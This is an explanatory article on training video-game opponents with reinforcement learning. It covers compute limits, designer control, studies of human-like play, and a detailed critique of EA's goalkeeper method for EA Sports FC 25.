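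The designers could choose a broad style of play by changing the size of that penalty. With a full penalty the agents became cautious and defensive, with half they balanced attack and defence, and with none they attacked early but were slow to learn to defend. However, the designers could not specify a particular habit by rewarding or penalising it.

According to Gillberg and colleagues, most game developers lack the expertise to write good reward functions. Experience with one game also transfers poorly to the next. Zhao and colleagues found that learning algorithms that worked well on standard research games needed heavy tuning for EA's games, so engineering work and computing costs grew in proportion to the number of games.

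### A few milliseconds on the player's machine

A game running at 60 frames a second has 16.7 milliseconds to compute each frame, including physics, animation and drawing. Durst, Xie and colleagues say in *Learning to Move Like Professional Counter-Strike Players* (2024) that commercial shooters typically allow their AI a few milliseconds on one processor core. An earlier Counter-Strike bot that played from the screen image needed about 800 times that much computing.

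Their own network controls the movement of both teams. It runs for 8 milliseconds once every 16 steps of the game, an average of 0.5 milliseconds per step. Steps are only about 7.8 milliseconds apart, so the game would stutter if it waited for the network to finish. To avoid this, the game would have to run the network in the background or spread the calculation over several steps.

EA gave the goalkeeper 200 microseconds per decision to collect observations and run the network, about 1.2% of a frame at 60 frames a second. On the weakest hardware tested, a network with about 300,000 parameters took 170 microseconds in total. GT Sophy's policy is about 42 times as large. If the time grew in proportion, one decision would take around 7 milliseconds, nearly half a frame for a single character.

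Observing the game can take longer than running the network. For the soldiers in Battlefield 6, Sestini and colleagues ruled out the common method of detecting obstacles, tracing lines outwards from each soldier, because it was too slow. Instead, they built a small map of each soldier's surroundings from data that the game prepares when it starts. In a comparison test, tracing 24 lines took 27 microseconds, while building the map took 14. For 100 soldiers, that would reduce the total from 2.7 to 1.4 milliseconds. But the map leaves out upper floors, moving obstacles and destroyed scenery, all of which matter in a Battlefield game.

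These limits rule out large networks, but trained opponents can still run on smaller ones. Roller Champions kept to its target of 30 frames a second even when trained agents replaced every player.

### What designers give up

A designer who wants a guard to wait two seconds before shooting can change one number in a behaviour tree. A trained network has no separate setting for the delay because the same parameters produce all of the guard's behaviour, so training the guard to wait longer may also change how it walks or takes cover.

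*A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* argues that game companies value predictability and designer control over more advanced but less predictable methods. *Combining Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees for NPCs in Video Games* (2025) cites a recent study that found characters based on behaviour trees still more viable than those based on machine learning. It suggests that part of the reason may be a lack of good tools for understanding and controlling trained characters, which more computing power would not provide.

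The usual compromise is to keep the tree and train only one part of it. In Battlefield 6, EA trained the soldiers' movement and left aiming and shooting to hand-written code. A soldier with trained movement won 11 of 20 test duels against a fully hand-written one. Twenty duels are too few to show which was better, but the trained and hand-written parts did work together. Designers can still edit the rest of the tree, but they give up some of the coordination that made AlphaStar strong, because AlphaStar had a single network that learned to coordinate nearly everything it did.

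### Hand-written AI has to keep up too

Changes to the game also break hand-written AI. EA turned to reinforcement learning for its helicopters partly because the flight physics kept changing and nobody had time to keep rewriting the controls. Constant change favored training in that case because retraining uses mostly machine time rather than the time of programmers who know the system.

Hand-written opponents need more upkeep as a game grows. Zhao and colleagues say that traditional AI is becoming harder to extend as game worlds get larger and their content keeps changing. Durst and colleagues argue that nobody could write rules for every situation that ten players can create on a Counter-Strike map. EA Sports FC has a new edition every year, so its programmers have to maintain the goalkeeper's rules long after writing them. Comparing hand-written and trained opponents fairly would require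 knowing how many hours studios spend on each, and studios rarely publish those figures.

Better methods can also shorten training. Bairamian and colleagues considered AlphaStar's kind of league impractical for a game that may change daily, so they looked for a quicker way to train exploiters. They gave the exploiter access to the value function of the agent it was trying to beat:

exploiter's reward = game reward − αγ max Q(s′, a)

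Here Q is the opponent's estimate of its own prospects after the exploiter's move, and α, set to 0.01 in For Honor, keeps this extra term small. The exploiter can so learn which moves hurt its opponent without waiting for the end of the duel. In 24 hours, using two GPUs and one machine to run the game, the league produced 11 successful exploiters. The main agent that trained against them won 66% to 80% of its duels against agents from three other versions of the league. All the fighters were of one type and no humans took part, so the results show faster training but don't demonstrate professional-level play.

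Large publishers can also share the preparation between games. EA has a central training system that works with its own engine as well as Unity and Unreal, and its teams can exchange models and settings. Sony had its own consoles to train on. Few small studios could match this. In GDC's survey, 77% of respondents at independent studios less than five years old worked with fewer than 20 people. GT Sophy's initial team had a dozen people, which would be most of the staff at a studio that size.

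### If computing were free

If computing were free, a studio could run thousands of copies of its game at normal speed and avoid the faults that come from running it faster. It could routinely collect a billion steps overnight. Training would still take time, because each update builds on the one before. In OpenAI's experiment, eight times as many machines made learning only about 2.5 times as fast. But a studio could fit in a long training run even if its game changed every two weeks.

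The studio would still need programmers to connect the agent to the game and maintain that connection as the game changed. It could test a hundred reward functions at once, but somebody would have to decide which of the resulting opponents suited the game. Zhao and colleagues rely on designers for this, because a studio cannot measure how players will respond before the game is released.

Even if computing were free for the studio, the customer's console would be no faster. Free computing might still help indirectly, since the studio could train a large network and then use distillation, as Tencent did for Honor of Kings, to transfer its skill to a small one. The small network would still have to run within the same time limit.

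Faster retraining would give designers their corrections sooner, but they still could not edit the network directly. If they found shortly before release that the guards were shooting too early, they could retrain them within hours. They would then have to check the guards' walking, hiding and aiming again before shipping the game.

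## What does human-like play mean, and does training to win produce it?

"Human-like" can mean that an agent is about as good as a person, that it chooses the actions people chose in recorded games, or that people who watch it can't tell it from a human player. An agent can pass one of these tests and fail another. Training only to win or to finish a task has mostly produced play that people recognise as artificial. But much of the difference disappeared when researchers penalised a few obvious faults or kept the agent's play close to recorded human play.

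### Skill and style

Zhao and colleagues at EA separate skill from style. Skill is how efficiently an agent completes its task. They describe style only loosely, as how a player engages with the game and what makes it enjoyable for that player. People can reach only some combinations of skill and style. A person could play a soldier who charges at every enemy, but not one who also never misses.

EA's own projects needed very different combinations. The designers of The Sims Mobile, a game about everyday life, wanted to know whether different careers were about equally hard to complete. Style hardly mattered, so the team skipped machine learning and used A*, a standard method of searching for the shortest route to a goal.

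In another mobile game, the designers wanted to see how fast a competent player would progress. The team trained some agents with complete information and others with only what a player could see or work out. The second group learned more slowly and kept trying unavailable actions, so the team wondered whether people had the same trouble. After more feedback from players, the designers decided that the game needed clearer visual cues. The agents with complete information could not have revealed this problem because they received a list of the available actions.

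Zhao and colleagues also sketch a way to put a number on style. It compares how often two players use the same sequences of actions. The weights in their printed formula do not add up to 1, which their stated range of 0 to 1 requires. With the weights rescaled, the distance between players V and W is

D(V, W) = (1 − λ) Σ λⁿ d(vₙ, wₙ) + λᴺ⁺¹ d(v_N, w_N)

where the sum runs from n = 0 to N. Here vₙ and wₙ describe how often each player takes each action after a given series of n earlier actions, and d measures how far apart the two descriptions are. Suppose two players shoot and hide equally often, but one alternates while the other fires several shots before hiding. Single actions give a distance of 0, and pairs of actions might give 0.6. With N = 1 and λ = 0.5, the style distance is 0.3. Raising λ to 0.8 puts more weight on the pairs and increases it to 0.48.

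A designer could use this distance to check whether a new version of an agent still plays like the old one, but it doesn't show whether a player would notice the difference. A brief twitch before every shot might barely change the frequencies and still look wrong to players.

### Matching recorded actions

A simpler test puts the agent in situations from recorded games and counts how often its preferred action matches the human player's. The developers of Maia, a chess engine trained on human games, used this kind of test. *CogniPlay* (2025) argues that such a test is not enough by itself, because a program can predict human moves well without behaving like a person in unfamiliar situations.

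The test also penalises reasonable alternatives. If half of all players jump over an enemy and the other half jump on it, no agent can match more than half of them. The test also covers only situations that human players reached. An agent that makes one odd mistake may end up somewhere no human player went, where there is no human play to compare it with.

### Why training to win leads elsewhere

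Unlike agents, people have hands that get tired, limited attention, and timing that varies. EA's early goalkeeper never stood still because it was not penalised for moving, and OpenAI Five reacted as quickly in a crowded fight as in an empty field. When two ways of playing earn the same reward, training does not favour the one a person would choose, and it favours a strange way if that earns slightly more.

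*On Multi-Agent Learning in Team Sports Games* (Zhao, Borovikov and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from a simplified ball game. The agent received 1 point for a goal and 0.8 for winning the ball, and lost the same amounts when the opponent did either. A version trained with PPO learned to take the ball and wander around its own half until time ran out. The built-in opponent never chased anyone there, so the agent could keep its 0.8 points without risk. When the researchers trained it against another learned agent, which did chase the ball, it started to attack and scored 86% of the goals.

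The opponent was therefore as important as the reward. In a two-against-two version of the game, EA found that teammates can matter as much. An agent with a hand-written teammate became an attacker and scored 54% of all goals in its matches. EA then trained a second agent with the same reward but with the attacker as its teammate. The second agent mostly defended and passed, and scored 26% of the goals. A designer who wants a particular style can't rely on the reward function alone.

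Zhao and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning of this kind was unlikely to produce human-like agents. They planned to use imitation for movement and reinforcement learning for strategy. But their paper described work in progress and included no test with human judges.

### Two tests of walking across a map

Researchers at Microsoft and the game studio Ninja Theory had judges assess agents on an ordinary task, finding their way across a map. In *Navigation Turing Test (NTT)*, Devlin, Georgescu and colleagues (2021) trained two agents to reach one of 16 places in a modern combat game. The agents earned rewards for getting closer and arriving, and lost points for dying and for every step they took. Nothing in the reward concerned how they moved. One agent received only numbers, such as the direction of the goal. The other also received a coarse image showing how far away things were.

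Sixty Microsoft employees watched pairs of short videos and picked the one more likely to show a human. Half of them compared people with the agent with the image and were right 84% of the time, while the other half compared people with the numbers-only agent and were right 77% of the time. Both agents reached their goals reliably, but that skill was not enough to make them look human.

The two groups also compared the agents with each other, and both groups more often found the agent with the image more human-like, even though judges had more easily told that agent apart from a person. The groups consisted of different people and saw different videos, which may explain the contradiction. The contradiction shows that human-likeness scores from different tests are hard to compare.

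Collecting such judgements for every new version of an agent takes time, so Devlin and colleagues also trained programs to act as judges. The best ones distinguished human players from agents 85% of the time. None was good at predicting which of two agents people would find more human-like, which developers need to know when trying to improve an agent. The researchers advise against using these programs to reward agents during training, because an agent could learn to exploit the programs' mistakes.

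Milani, Juliani and colleagues (2023), in *Navigates Like Me*, fixed the agents more directly. They watched the recordings and saw that the agents swung the camera wildly, ran into walls, and sometimes moved too slowly. They took the agent with image input and added a small penalty for each fault. They also gave it six turning angles on each side instead of three, and reduced the smallest from 30 degrees to 18. Some of the jerkiness had come from the old controls, which didn't allow gentle turns.

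The new agent reached its goal about as fast as the old ones, in around 12 seconds. Each judge saw six pairs of videos. The typical judge picked out the human in five of the six pairs with either old agent, but in only three with the new one, the number expected from guessing. The new agent did not learn from recordings of people. So, at least for walking, an agent trained by reinforcement learning can look human if somebody identifies what looks wrong and penalises it.

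All 92 judges of the new agent watched the same six pairs, so the evidence is narrower than it may appear. A typical score of three out of six is also a coarse measure, because judges who were right 55% of the time would typically get it too. The judges only watched the agent, whereas someone playing against it could have blocked its path to see what it did.

The judges' explanations are useful to designers. Milani and colleagues analysed 395 of them and found that the judges mentioned smooth movement most often. But the less accurate judges were more likely to take smoothness as a sign of a machine, apparently because they expected an AI to move perfectly.

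The judges also disagreed about what "human" meant. One objected that such a high jump would badly hurt a real person, while another thought that a distracted player might well bump into a wall. A studio has to decide whether an agent should behave like a person in the game's world or like someone playing the game. An agent that replaces an absent player should make a player's mistakes, while a guard in a story should move like a guard.

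### Staying close to human data

Unlike penalties, which work for faults that somebody can name, recordings of human play can also pass on habits that nobody has put into words. *Learning Human-Like RL Agents Through Trajectory Optimization With Action Quantization* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) limited agents to short sequences of actions distilled from human recordings. The agents still learned from reward, but they had to combine pieces of human movement to earn it. Judges then watched pairs of videos and chose the more human-like one in each pair.

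| In the video | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| A human | 74% |
| RLPD with human action sequences | 71% |
| SAC with human action sequences | 61% |
| IQL with human action sequences | 61% |
| Imitation alone | 43% |
| RLPD | 38% |
| IQL | 38% |
| SAC | 14% |

EA used the SAC algorithm for its goalkeeper, and Sony AI adapted it for GT Sophy. RLPD and IQL are two other algorithms that can learn from recorded data. The clearest comparison is between SAC with and without the human sequences, because the learning algorithm is the same in both. Restricting SAC's actions to those sequences raised its share from 14% to 61%. Plain imitation did worse than any of the restricted agents, so copying people more directly did not make an agent look more like them.

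These agents controlled a simulated robot hand, so the result may not carry over to games. The judges also saw the agents only near their best, whereas a player would see their worse attempts too. *Enhancing Human-Likeness in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Hierarchical Macro Action Quantization* (2026), a follow-up with 22 judges, describes the procedure it took from the earlier study. The researchers recorded 25 attempts by each agent at each task, ranked them by success and human-likeness, and showed judges only videos from the top five.

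In *Stack more levels*, Arimura, Li and Togelius (2026) first trained Super Mario agents with PPO on computer-generated levels, rewarding three styles of play: running to the finish, killing enemies and collecting coins. Agents trained on 50,000 levels could finish 65% to 86% of 1,000 new levels when given ten attempts at each. The three styles were clearly different. But in situations from 95 recordings of human play, the agents' preferred action matched the person's only 1.5% of the time.

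The researchers then continued the training with a second network, the discriminator, which learns to tell human actions from the agent's. The agent receives an extra reward for actions that look human to it:

r = log D − log(1 − D)

D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the action came from a person. The reward is 0 when D is 0.5, about 2.2 when D is 0.9, and about −2.2 when D is 0.1. Devlin and colleagues warned against rewarding agents with a fixed judge, but this discriminator keeps learning as the agent changes, so its mistakes are harder to exploit for long.

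| Training | Agreement with human actions | Difference in overall mix of actions (0 = identical) |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.5% | 0.643 |
| PPO, then imitation | 32.4% | 0.218 |
| Imitation only | 39.7% | 0.103 |

Agents trained by imitation alone matched the recordings most closely, but they played less well and their styles were hard to tell apart. Many recordings had served as examples for more than one style. Fine-tuning the PPO agents kept the styles distinct and strengthened two of them. The coin collector, for example, went from picking up 57% of the coins to 92%. The enemy-killer improved least in human-likeness, reaching only 19% agreement.

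The 1.5% probably makes the original agents look stranger than they were. Mario has five buttons and so at most 32 combinations, so choosing combinations at random would match people at least 3% of the time. An agent can score below that if it habitually holds down a button that makes no difference, even when Mario moves just as he would for a human player. Arimura and colleagues also chose the strength of the imitation reward that gave the highest agreement, which favours their method on this measure. They claim human-likeness only for single actions, and they didn't ask judges whether the agents looked more human.

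### Choosing which human habits to keep

Recordings of human play include beginners, people who wander off and people who spoil the game for others. An agent that imitates everybody learns these behaviors too. AlphaStar's developers partly addressed this by using replays from better players, but a designer may want something more specific than good play.

Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, borrowed the solution from chatbots, which companies first train on huge amounts of text and then tune with people's preferences. They trained a network on 9,875 hours of play from Bleeding Edge, a team combat game by Ninja Theory. The network took the screen image as input and controlled a virtual gamepad. The test was to cross a small island to one of three jump pads that launch players into the main area. The agent reached a pad 56% of the time. More training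 on 300 good examples raised this to 89%, and the agent used the three pads about equally often, as in the examples.

The researchers then tried to make the agent prefer one pad. They compared pairs of its attempts and trained a reward model, a network that predicts which attempt the designer would prefer:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

r_A and r_B are the scores that the model gives the two attempts. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the model predicts a 73% chance that the designer prefers A. With about 100 comparisons, it predicted more than 90% of the preferences correctly, and the researchers estimate that a person could make that many in under an hour. The agent then practised for about a day of game time with these scores as its reward, and learned to go to the left pad consistently.

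The right pad should have been no harder to reach, but with the same method the agent got there only about 40% of the time. It had almost never gone there from the two starting points on the right side, so it had few successes to learn from. An extra round of training on the best fifth of its earlier attempts solved the problem. A designer who asks for a rare habit could have the same problem.

Jelley and colleagues generated the preferences with a rule instead of asking a designer. Real designers would be less consistent and would presumably care about qualities that are harder to judge than the choice of jump pad. The study also measured only where the agent went, so judges like those in the navigation tests would have to assess whether it still moved like a person after a day of training to maximize reward.

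### Do players enjoy human-like opponents more?

Players seem to enjoy a game more when they believe their opponent is human. *Game AI Not Fun?* (Ito, 2026) reviewed 20 experiments and combined the results of nine. The average difference was 0.63 standard deviations in favour of human opponents. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen player facing a supposed human would enjoy the game more than one facing a computer about 67% of the time.

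In six of those nine experiments, the researchers deceived at least some participants about who controlled the opponent. The difference in enjoyment therefore came largely from what people believed, and better behaviour might not remove it if players are told that the opponent is a computer. A studio could hide this, but Milani and colleagues say they do not want to deceive players. More than half of the 20 studies also used simple games such as rock-paper-scissors or dividing money, which are very different from a football match or a shooter.

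There is much less evidence on whether more human-like behaviour makes a computer opponent more fun. In *Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games*, Hösch, Sestini and colleagues (2026) had 15 people play a two-against-two shooter in which teams fight to hold a zone. The players faced a hand-written behaviour tree, a single network trained on the whole game, and a system in which a language model chose among four trained skills twice a second.

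| Opponent | Chosen as most human-like | Rounds won against people |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with trained skills | 9 of 15 players | 25.6% |
| Single trained network | 5 of 15 | 1.1% |
| Behaviour tree | 1 of 15 | 13.3% |

The version with the language model also received the highest average rating for enjoyment, and the behaviour tree received the lowest. This fits the idea that human-like opponents are more fun, but the language model's team also won the most rounds, so players may simply have enjoyed closer matches. With 15 players, nine votes against five could easily be chance. None of the opponents seemed very human, since the best average was 2.8 out of 5, below the neutral point of 3.

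The comments are more informative than the ratings. Players noticed that the behaviour tree's soldiers ran straight to the zone as if they knew where it was, stood still while holding it, and went for health at the same point every time. A programmer could fix much of this without training a model, by making the soldiers look for the zone first and varying when they retreat. The single network repeatedly kept its distance and sniped. Players disagreed about jumping, which some saw as human dodging and others as a sign of a machine.

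Many papers assume that players enjoy human-like opponents but don't measure enjoyment. Milani and colleagues cite earlier research showing that players prefer such opponents, but they asked their own judges only which video looked human. Zhao and colleagues say that how to measure fun is still an open research question, and they relied on designers' judgement instead. But a designer who has worked on a game for two years may enjoy different things from a customer playing it on the first evening.

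### Is human-like play cheaper?

Human-like play can need far less computing than superhuman play. In one of EA's projects, designers wanted characters for an open-world shooter who could play aggressively, sneak, explore or snipe from one spot. A designer demonstrated a style by playing for about five minutes. The program stored what the designer did in each situation and repeated it in similar ones. If the program did something wrong, the designer could take over mid-game and show it what to do. The program then played by itself to produce 5 to 20 times as much data, which the team used to train a small network.

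The whole process took a few hours on one ordinary processor. Zhao and colleagues compare this with an early OpenAI bot for one-on-one Dota 2, which used 60,000 processor cores and 256 GPUs to practise for about 300 years of game time every day. They acknowledge that the comparison is uneven, since their characters did not have to reach any particular level of skill or pursue long-term goals. A studio may not need those abilities in a sneaky guard, but it does need them in a convincing stand-in for a good player.

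Saving computing this way requires human data or human judgement. Jelley and colleagues had 9,875 hours of play because Bleeding Edge had been on sale since 2020. A studio with an unreleased game and 20 testers, each playing 40 hours a week, would need about 12 weeks to collect that much, and a major change to the game during that time could make the early recordings useless. The researchers suggest that a model trained on similar games might reduce the amount needed, but they did not test this.

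Studios can still use the cheaper methods for a new game. Milani and colleagues needed people who could see what was wrong with an agent's movement, and then judges to check the result. They paid the judges about $15 an hour, so all 92 would have cost around $700 if the survey took half an hour. EA later used experts' ratings in a similar way for its football goalkeeper. Any studio can also record five minutes of demonstrations, though the agent then learns the habits of one designer, who already knows where everything is on the map.

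## What did a method built for a studio achieve in EA Sports FC 25?

EA trained a new goalkeeper for its football game in less than a day on one workstation. In the company's main test, it stopped 73.5% of shots, compared with 65.6% for the hand-written goalkeeper. Sestini and colleagues, whose October 2025 paper has since been revised, present their method as an alternative to the kind of training used for OpenAI Five and AlphaStar. They wanted it to beat hand-written AI in both results and human-likeness, train quickly, and let developers correct an agent without starting again. The evidence for the saves and the speed is good, but the evidence for human-likeness is weaker, and the corrections partly undid one another.

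The work focused on the goalkeeper's positioning because the keeper's AI lagged behind the outfield players' hand-written AI, which was already advanced.

### Fourteen hours of football

The main training run lasted 600,000 environment steps. At twelve decisions a second, that is

600,000 ÷ 12 = 50,000 seconds, or 13.9 hours of play

GT Sophy drove for 45,000 hours and used about 2,700 times as many steps as the goalkeeper. Goalkeeping is an easier problem than racing, so the ratio is weak evidence of which method learns more efficiently. Each practice situation lasted at most 300 decisions, or 25 seconds, so the keeper never had to plan further ahead than that.

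The workstation had one Nvidia A6000 GPU and a 32-core processor. It ran four copies of a stripped-down version of the game, with the same physics and rules but little of the graphics, at three times normal speed. Four copies could produce at most 4 × 3 × 12 = 144 decisions a second, which is close to the 120 mentioned earlier. (The earlier figure of five copies comes from EA's later paper.)

Renting an A100 for the 18 to 24 hours of training would cost at most $48 at Google's 2026 price. The paper doesn't break down those hours, so a studio can't tell from it whether a faster game or a faster GPU would shorten training more.

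EA limited the policy to five layers of 256 units so that it could run at 60 frames a second. Including players beyond the nearest nine in its input made no significant difference.

### Learning from the goalkeeper it would replace

The method builds on Soft Actor-Critic (SAC). Recordings of good play can help an untrained goalkeeper avoid much of its early failure, and EA could easily collect such recordings from the game's built-in goalkeeper.

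Before each phase of training, the built-in AI played 1,000 practice situations, and the computer stored every step with its reward under the new reward function. Each training batch then took 512 samples from these recordings and 512 from the agent's own play. This gives an untrained agent more successful attempts to learn from. If, for example, the agent stops 5% of shots, the built-in keeper stops 80%, and their attempts last about equally long, mixing them raises the share of samples from successful attempts from 5% to about 42%.

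The critic learns what the built-in keeper's moves led to, including the goals it conceded. This isn't imitation learning, because the agent isn't rewarded for copying those moves and can choose others.

That freedom means the critic also has to rate moves that neither keeper has tried, and a neural network's estimates for unfamiliar inputs can be far too high. The agent then pursues rewards that do not exist. EA limited these overestimates with layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside each layer to a standard size and so discourages extreme values. The combination comes from RLPD, one of the algorithms in the robot-hand comparison described earlier. RLPD also trains a larger group of critics, but EA left this out to reduce computation.

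EA wanted to beat the built-in goalkeeper, so recordings of its play were useful only for a while, and EA removed them from training partway through each phase. Recording 1,000 situations of up to 300 steps each would take at most 42 minutes at 120 steps a second. But a studio with a new game would first have to write a passable goalkeeper by hand.

### Why erasing the network helps

Every 100,000 steps, EA reset the policy and the critics to random parameters but kept the replay buffer. It then trained the new networks with 6,400 updates on the stored play while the game waited, before resuming the usual one update per new step. That is far fewer than the 100,000 updates between resets, though Sestini and colleagues call it "a vast number of offline updates".

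Deliberately destroying a trained network sounds wasteful. The reason for it lies in how often an agent reuses its oldest experience. Suppose each update draws b random samples from the buffer. When the buffer holds u steps, any one of them has about a b/u chance of being among the samples. Adding this up from the moment t when the agent collected a step until the end of training at T gives

expected uses ≈ b/t + b/(t + 1) + … + b/T ≈ b × ln(T / t)

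With b = 512 and T = 600,000, the numbers are very uneven:

| When the agent collected the step | Expected uses by the end |
|---|---|
| Step 25,000 | 1,627 |
| Step 300,000 | 355 |
| Step 590,000 | 9 |

EA's agent spent its first 25,000 steps acting at random. So without resets, a network would practise most on the play from which it has least to learn. (The batch may have drawn more of the agent's own steps after EA removed the recordings, which would change the counts but not the pattern.)

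*The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which proposed periodic resets, describes the result as a kind of overfitting, in which the network fits its early experience so closely that it can no longer make good use of later experience. A network reset at step 500,000 can learn from the whole buffer from its first update, and only 5% of that buffer is random play, whereas the original network was still drawing half its samples from random play at step 50,000. The reset network then learns to play better and fills the buffer with more useful experience. Two standard remedies for overfitting, penalising large parameters and randomly switching off units during training, did not solve the problem in cases where resets did.

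A network's plasticity is its ability to keep learning. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured it in simulated robots that received noisy observations. Critics lost less plasticity after each successive reset, until the loss between resets was negligible. With both resets and layer normalisation, some loss persisted after every reset. EA uses that combination, so its goalkeeper may still lose some plasticity, although nobody has measured this in the game.

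Each reset also makes the agent worse for a while, which shows up as a sharp drop in EA's learning curves. Customers never see this, but a developer must avoid choosing an agent saved soon after a reset. Newer methods are designed to avoid the drop. *AltNet* (2025) keeps a second network that takes over after each reset. *FIRE* (2026) is meant to restore the network's ability to learn while preserving more of what it has learned, and it matched or beat full resets in the paper's tests.

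Resets also allow more updates per step, or a higher replay ratio. *FIRE* cites earlier work in which one version of SAC could not benefit from a ratio above 1 without resets. BBF and SR-SPR, two methods EA drew on, use ratios of 8 and 16. EA stayed at 1, which limited the computation needed. Even at that ratio, each update used 512 samples, so the agent used each step about 500 times on average, whereas OpenAI Five learned more slowly when it used its data just two or three times.

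### From a rolling ball to seven against seven

A professional goalkeeper helped EA design the agent's exercises and reward function. The team first asked which situations goalkeepers face in training and turned those into exercises, then asked how a real goalkeeper would act in each one and derived the reward function from the answers. At this stage the exercises were simple enough to train and test an agent quickly, and the team cared more about how the agent moved than how many shots it saved.

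Training had three phases, with 11, 18 and 25 exercises. In one early exercise, the ball rolls slowly away from the goal and the only striker does nothing, so the agent can discover how to catch the ball. In another, a naive striker runs at the goal and shoots. The second phase adds corner kicks and pairs of strikers, who may pass instead of shooting. The third includes general seven-against-seven play and a harder version that pits seven of the game's best attackers against seven of its worst defenders, so the keeper can't rely on its defenders.

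The agent moved to the next phase once it succeeded in 90% of attempts. Each phase kept some exercises from the previous one so that the agent would not forget them. The reward function stayed the same, but people had to choose the exercises, the threshold and which exercises to keep.

### How much better the new goalkeeper was

EA trained five goalkeeper agents from different random starting points and compared them with the built-in goalkeeper AI. One experienced player also tried to score against both.

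| Test | Trained keeper | Built-in keeper |
|---|---|---|
| Success in final-phase exercises | 90.0% | 82.6% |
| Saves from a single striker, 2,000 shots | 73.5% | 65.6% |
| Passes on 344 expert-written tests | 91.5% | 94.0% |
| Saves against the experienced player | 54.1% | 48.3% |
| Goals conceded to the experienced player | 25.3% | 29.1% |

Sestini and colleagues consider the 2,000 shots the most meaningful test, because the first row favours an agent trained on those exercises and the third favours the built-in AI. In the shooting test, a striker starts from random positions and varies the target, power and type of shot. The trained keepers' lead of 7.9 percentage points is far larger than the variation of about one point among the five. Luck alone would produce roughly that much variation over 2,000 shots, so the five agents were probably about equally good. A studio is therefore unlikely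 to need many attempts to get one good keeper.

EA built this test in much the same way as the exercises, and the striker was again a computer player, so the paper exaggerates a little when it describes the test as completely independent of the training.

The 344 expert-written tests mostly check whether the keeper acts sensibly, such as by moving to cover an exposed post or returning to a goal he has left open. The trained keepers failed eight or nine more tests than the built-in one. However, EA originally wrote the suite for the built-in AI, whose rules programmers can keep editing until it passes a test. Designers still care about these cases because a keeper can save more shots overall and yet do something foolish in a situation that players will remember.

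The trained keeper did better against a human player, as it had in the shooting test, but this result could easily be chance. The player faced a randomly chosen keeper in each of 400 short games without being told which, and each game ended with a goal, a catch or the ball going out. The design was sensible, but the trained keeper's save rate was only 5.9 percentage points higher. If the player faced each keeper about 200 times, the margin of error on that difference is about 10 points. Even with 400 games against each, it would be about 7. The paper nevertheless calls the trained agent "significantly more capable" of saving this player's shots.

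EA's headline figure is a 10% improvement in the "ball saving rate". None of the tests gives exactly that:

shooting test: 73.46 − 65.58 = 7.9 points, or 12% more saves

experienced player: 54.12 − 48.27 = 5.9 points, or 12% more saves

The paper's text says the trained keeper led the shooting test by almost 10 percentage points, but its table contradicts this. A figure of 10% overstates both results as a difference in percentage points and slightly understates them as a relative improvement.

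### What each part contributed

EA also trained agents with one part of the method removed. Performance fell most without the resets and the higher replay ratio, which Sestini and colleagues treat as one component and call fundamental. Because they removed the two together, the experiment cannot show how much each contributed.

Without the built-in keeper's recordings, the agent learned much more slowly at first but ended up about as good. The recordings therefore save time without limiting the final result, as EA had hoped. An agent trained only on the last of the three phases also reached similar performance, but it took longer and results varied more between runs. The last phase already contained easy exercises, so this agent could still learn from those early on. Without the 6,400 updates after each reset, results were about as good on average but less consistent, and some runs beat the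 full method. A small studio could probably start without those updates or the first two phases.

SAC without these additions needed four days to match the built-in AI. The full method outperformed the built-in AI in less than a day. By that comparison, it cut training time by more than 75%, so EA's headline claim of training 50% faster is conservative.

The method was less reliable outside football. EA tested it on four standard simulated robots with a limit of 100,000 steps, using recordings of mediocre performance instead of recordings of the game's built-in goalkeeper.

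| Simulated robot | Plain SAC | EA's method |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one leg) | 1,830 ± 480 | 1,911 ± 409 |
| HalfCheetah (two legs) | 1,401 ± 140 | 4,552 ± 129 |
| Ant (four legs) | 1,253 ± 36 | 1,767 ± 426 |
| Humanoid | 2,059 ± 555 | 605 ± 48 |

The method more than tripled the cheetah's score, made no clear difference to the hopper's, and cut the humanoid's to less than a third of what plain SAC achieved. Sestini and colleagues suggest that resets and heavy reuse of data may destabilise learning in a body with so many joints. But if they reset the networks only every 100,000 steps, as they did for the goalkeeper, the first reset would have come just as the training budget ran out. They don't mention a shorter interval, and unless they used one, something else must have gone wrong. The failure matters to a studio that wants to train a whole character's movement, because that task is more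 like the humanoid's than choosing a spot on the pitch is.

### Fixing one weakness at a time

Testers will always find situations that a trained agent handles badly. EA turns such a situation into an exercise and trains the agent on that alone for 200,000 steps, which takes three to six hours.

The procedure starts a new network with random parameters, whereas fine-tuning usually means continuing from the trained one. Half of each batch comes from the new exercise and half from the replay buffer of the earlier training, so the new network relearns the old skills from stored play. A studio that wants to make such corrections later has to keep the buffer, which matters more here than the trained network.

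EA tried this on three situations that its best agent found especially hard, one after another:

| Success rate | Original agent | After fix 1 | After fix 2 | After fix 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final-phase exercises | 90.0% | 88.0% | 88.4% | 88.6% |
| Situation 1 | 28.4% | 77.6% | 70.4% | 69.0% |
| Situation 2 | 13.8% | 0.1% | 60.4% | 49.2% |
| Situation 3 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 14.0% |
| Average | 33.0% | 41.4% | 54.8% | 55.2% |

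The first two fixes worked well and barely affected the keeper's general play, but the first also eliminated what little skill the keeper had in the second situation. The third fix gained 14 points in the third situation and lost 11 in the one EA had just repaired, so the average hardly moved. Sestini and colleagues say 14% is close to the best anyone could expect in the third situation, which makes the fix a poor trade.

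The way the batches are filled may explain part of this forgetting. After each fix, EA adds the new play to the old buffer. While the agent trained on the second situation, that situation supplied half of every batch. During the third fix, the old buffer held 600,000 steps from the original training and 200,000 from each earlier fix, so the second situation's share fell to

½ × 200,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 10%

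By the tenth fix, each earlier fix would supply about 4%. EA could try GT Sophy's remedy, which reserves a fixed share of every batch for each kind of exercise, but this would not help where two situations call for opposite behaviour.

The agent learned the first situation faster from half-and-half batches than when EA added the new play to the old buffer and sampled at random. With random sampling, it did not reach the same level in 200,000 steps. New play never made up more than a quarter of that buffer.

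### Who judged the goalkeeper human-like

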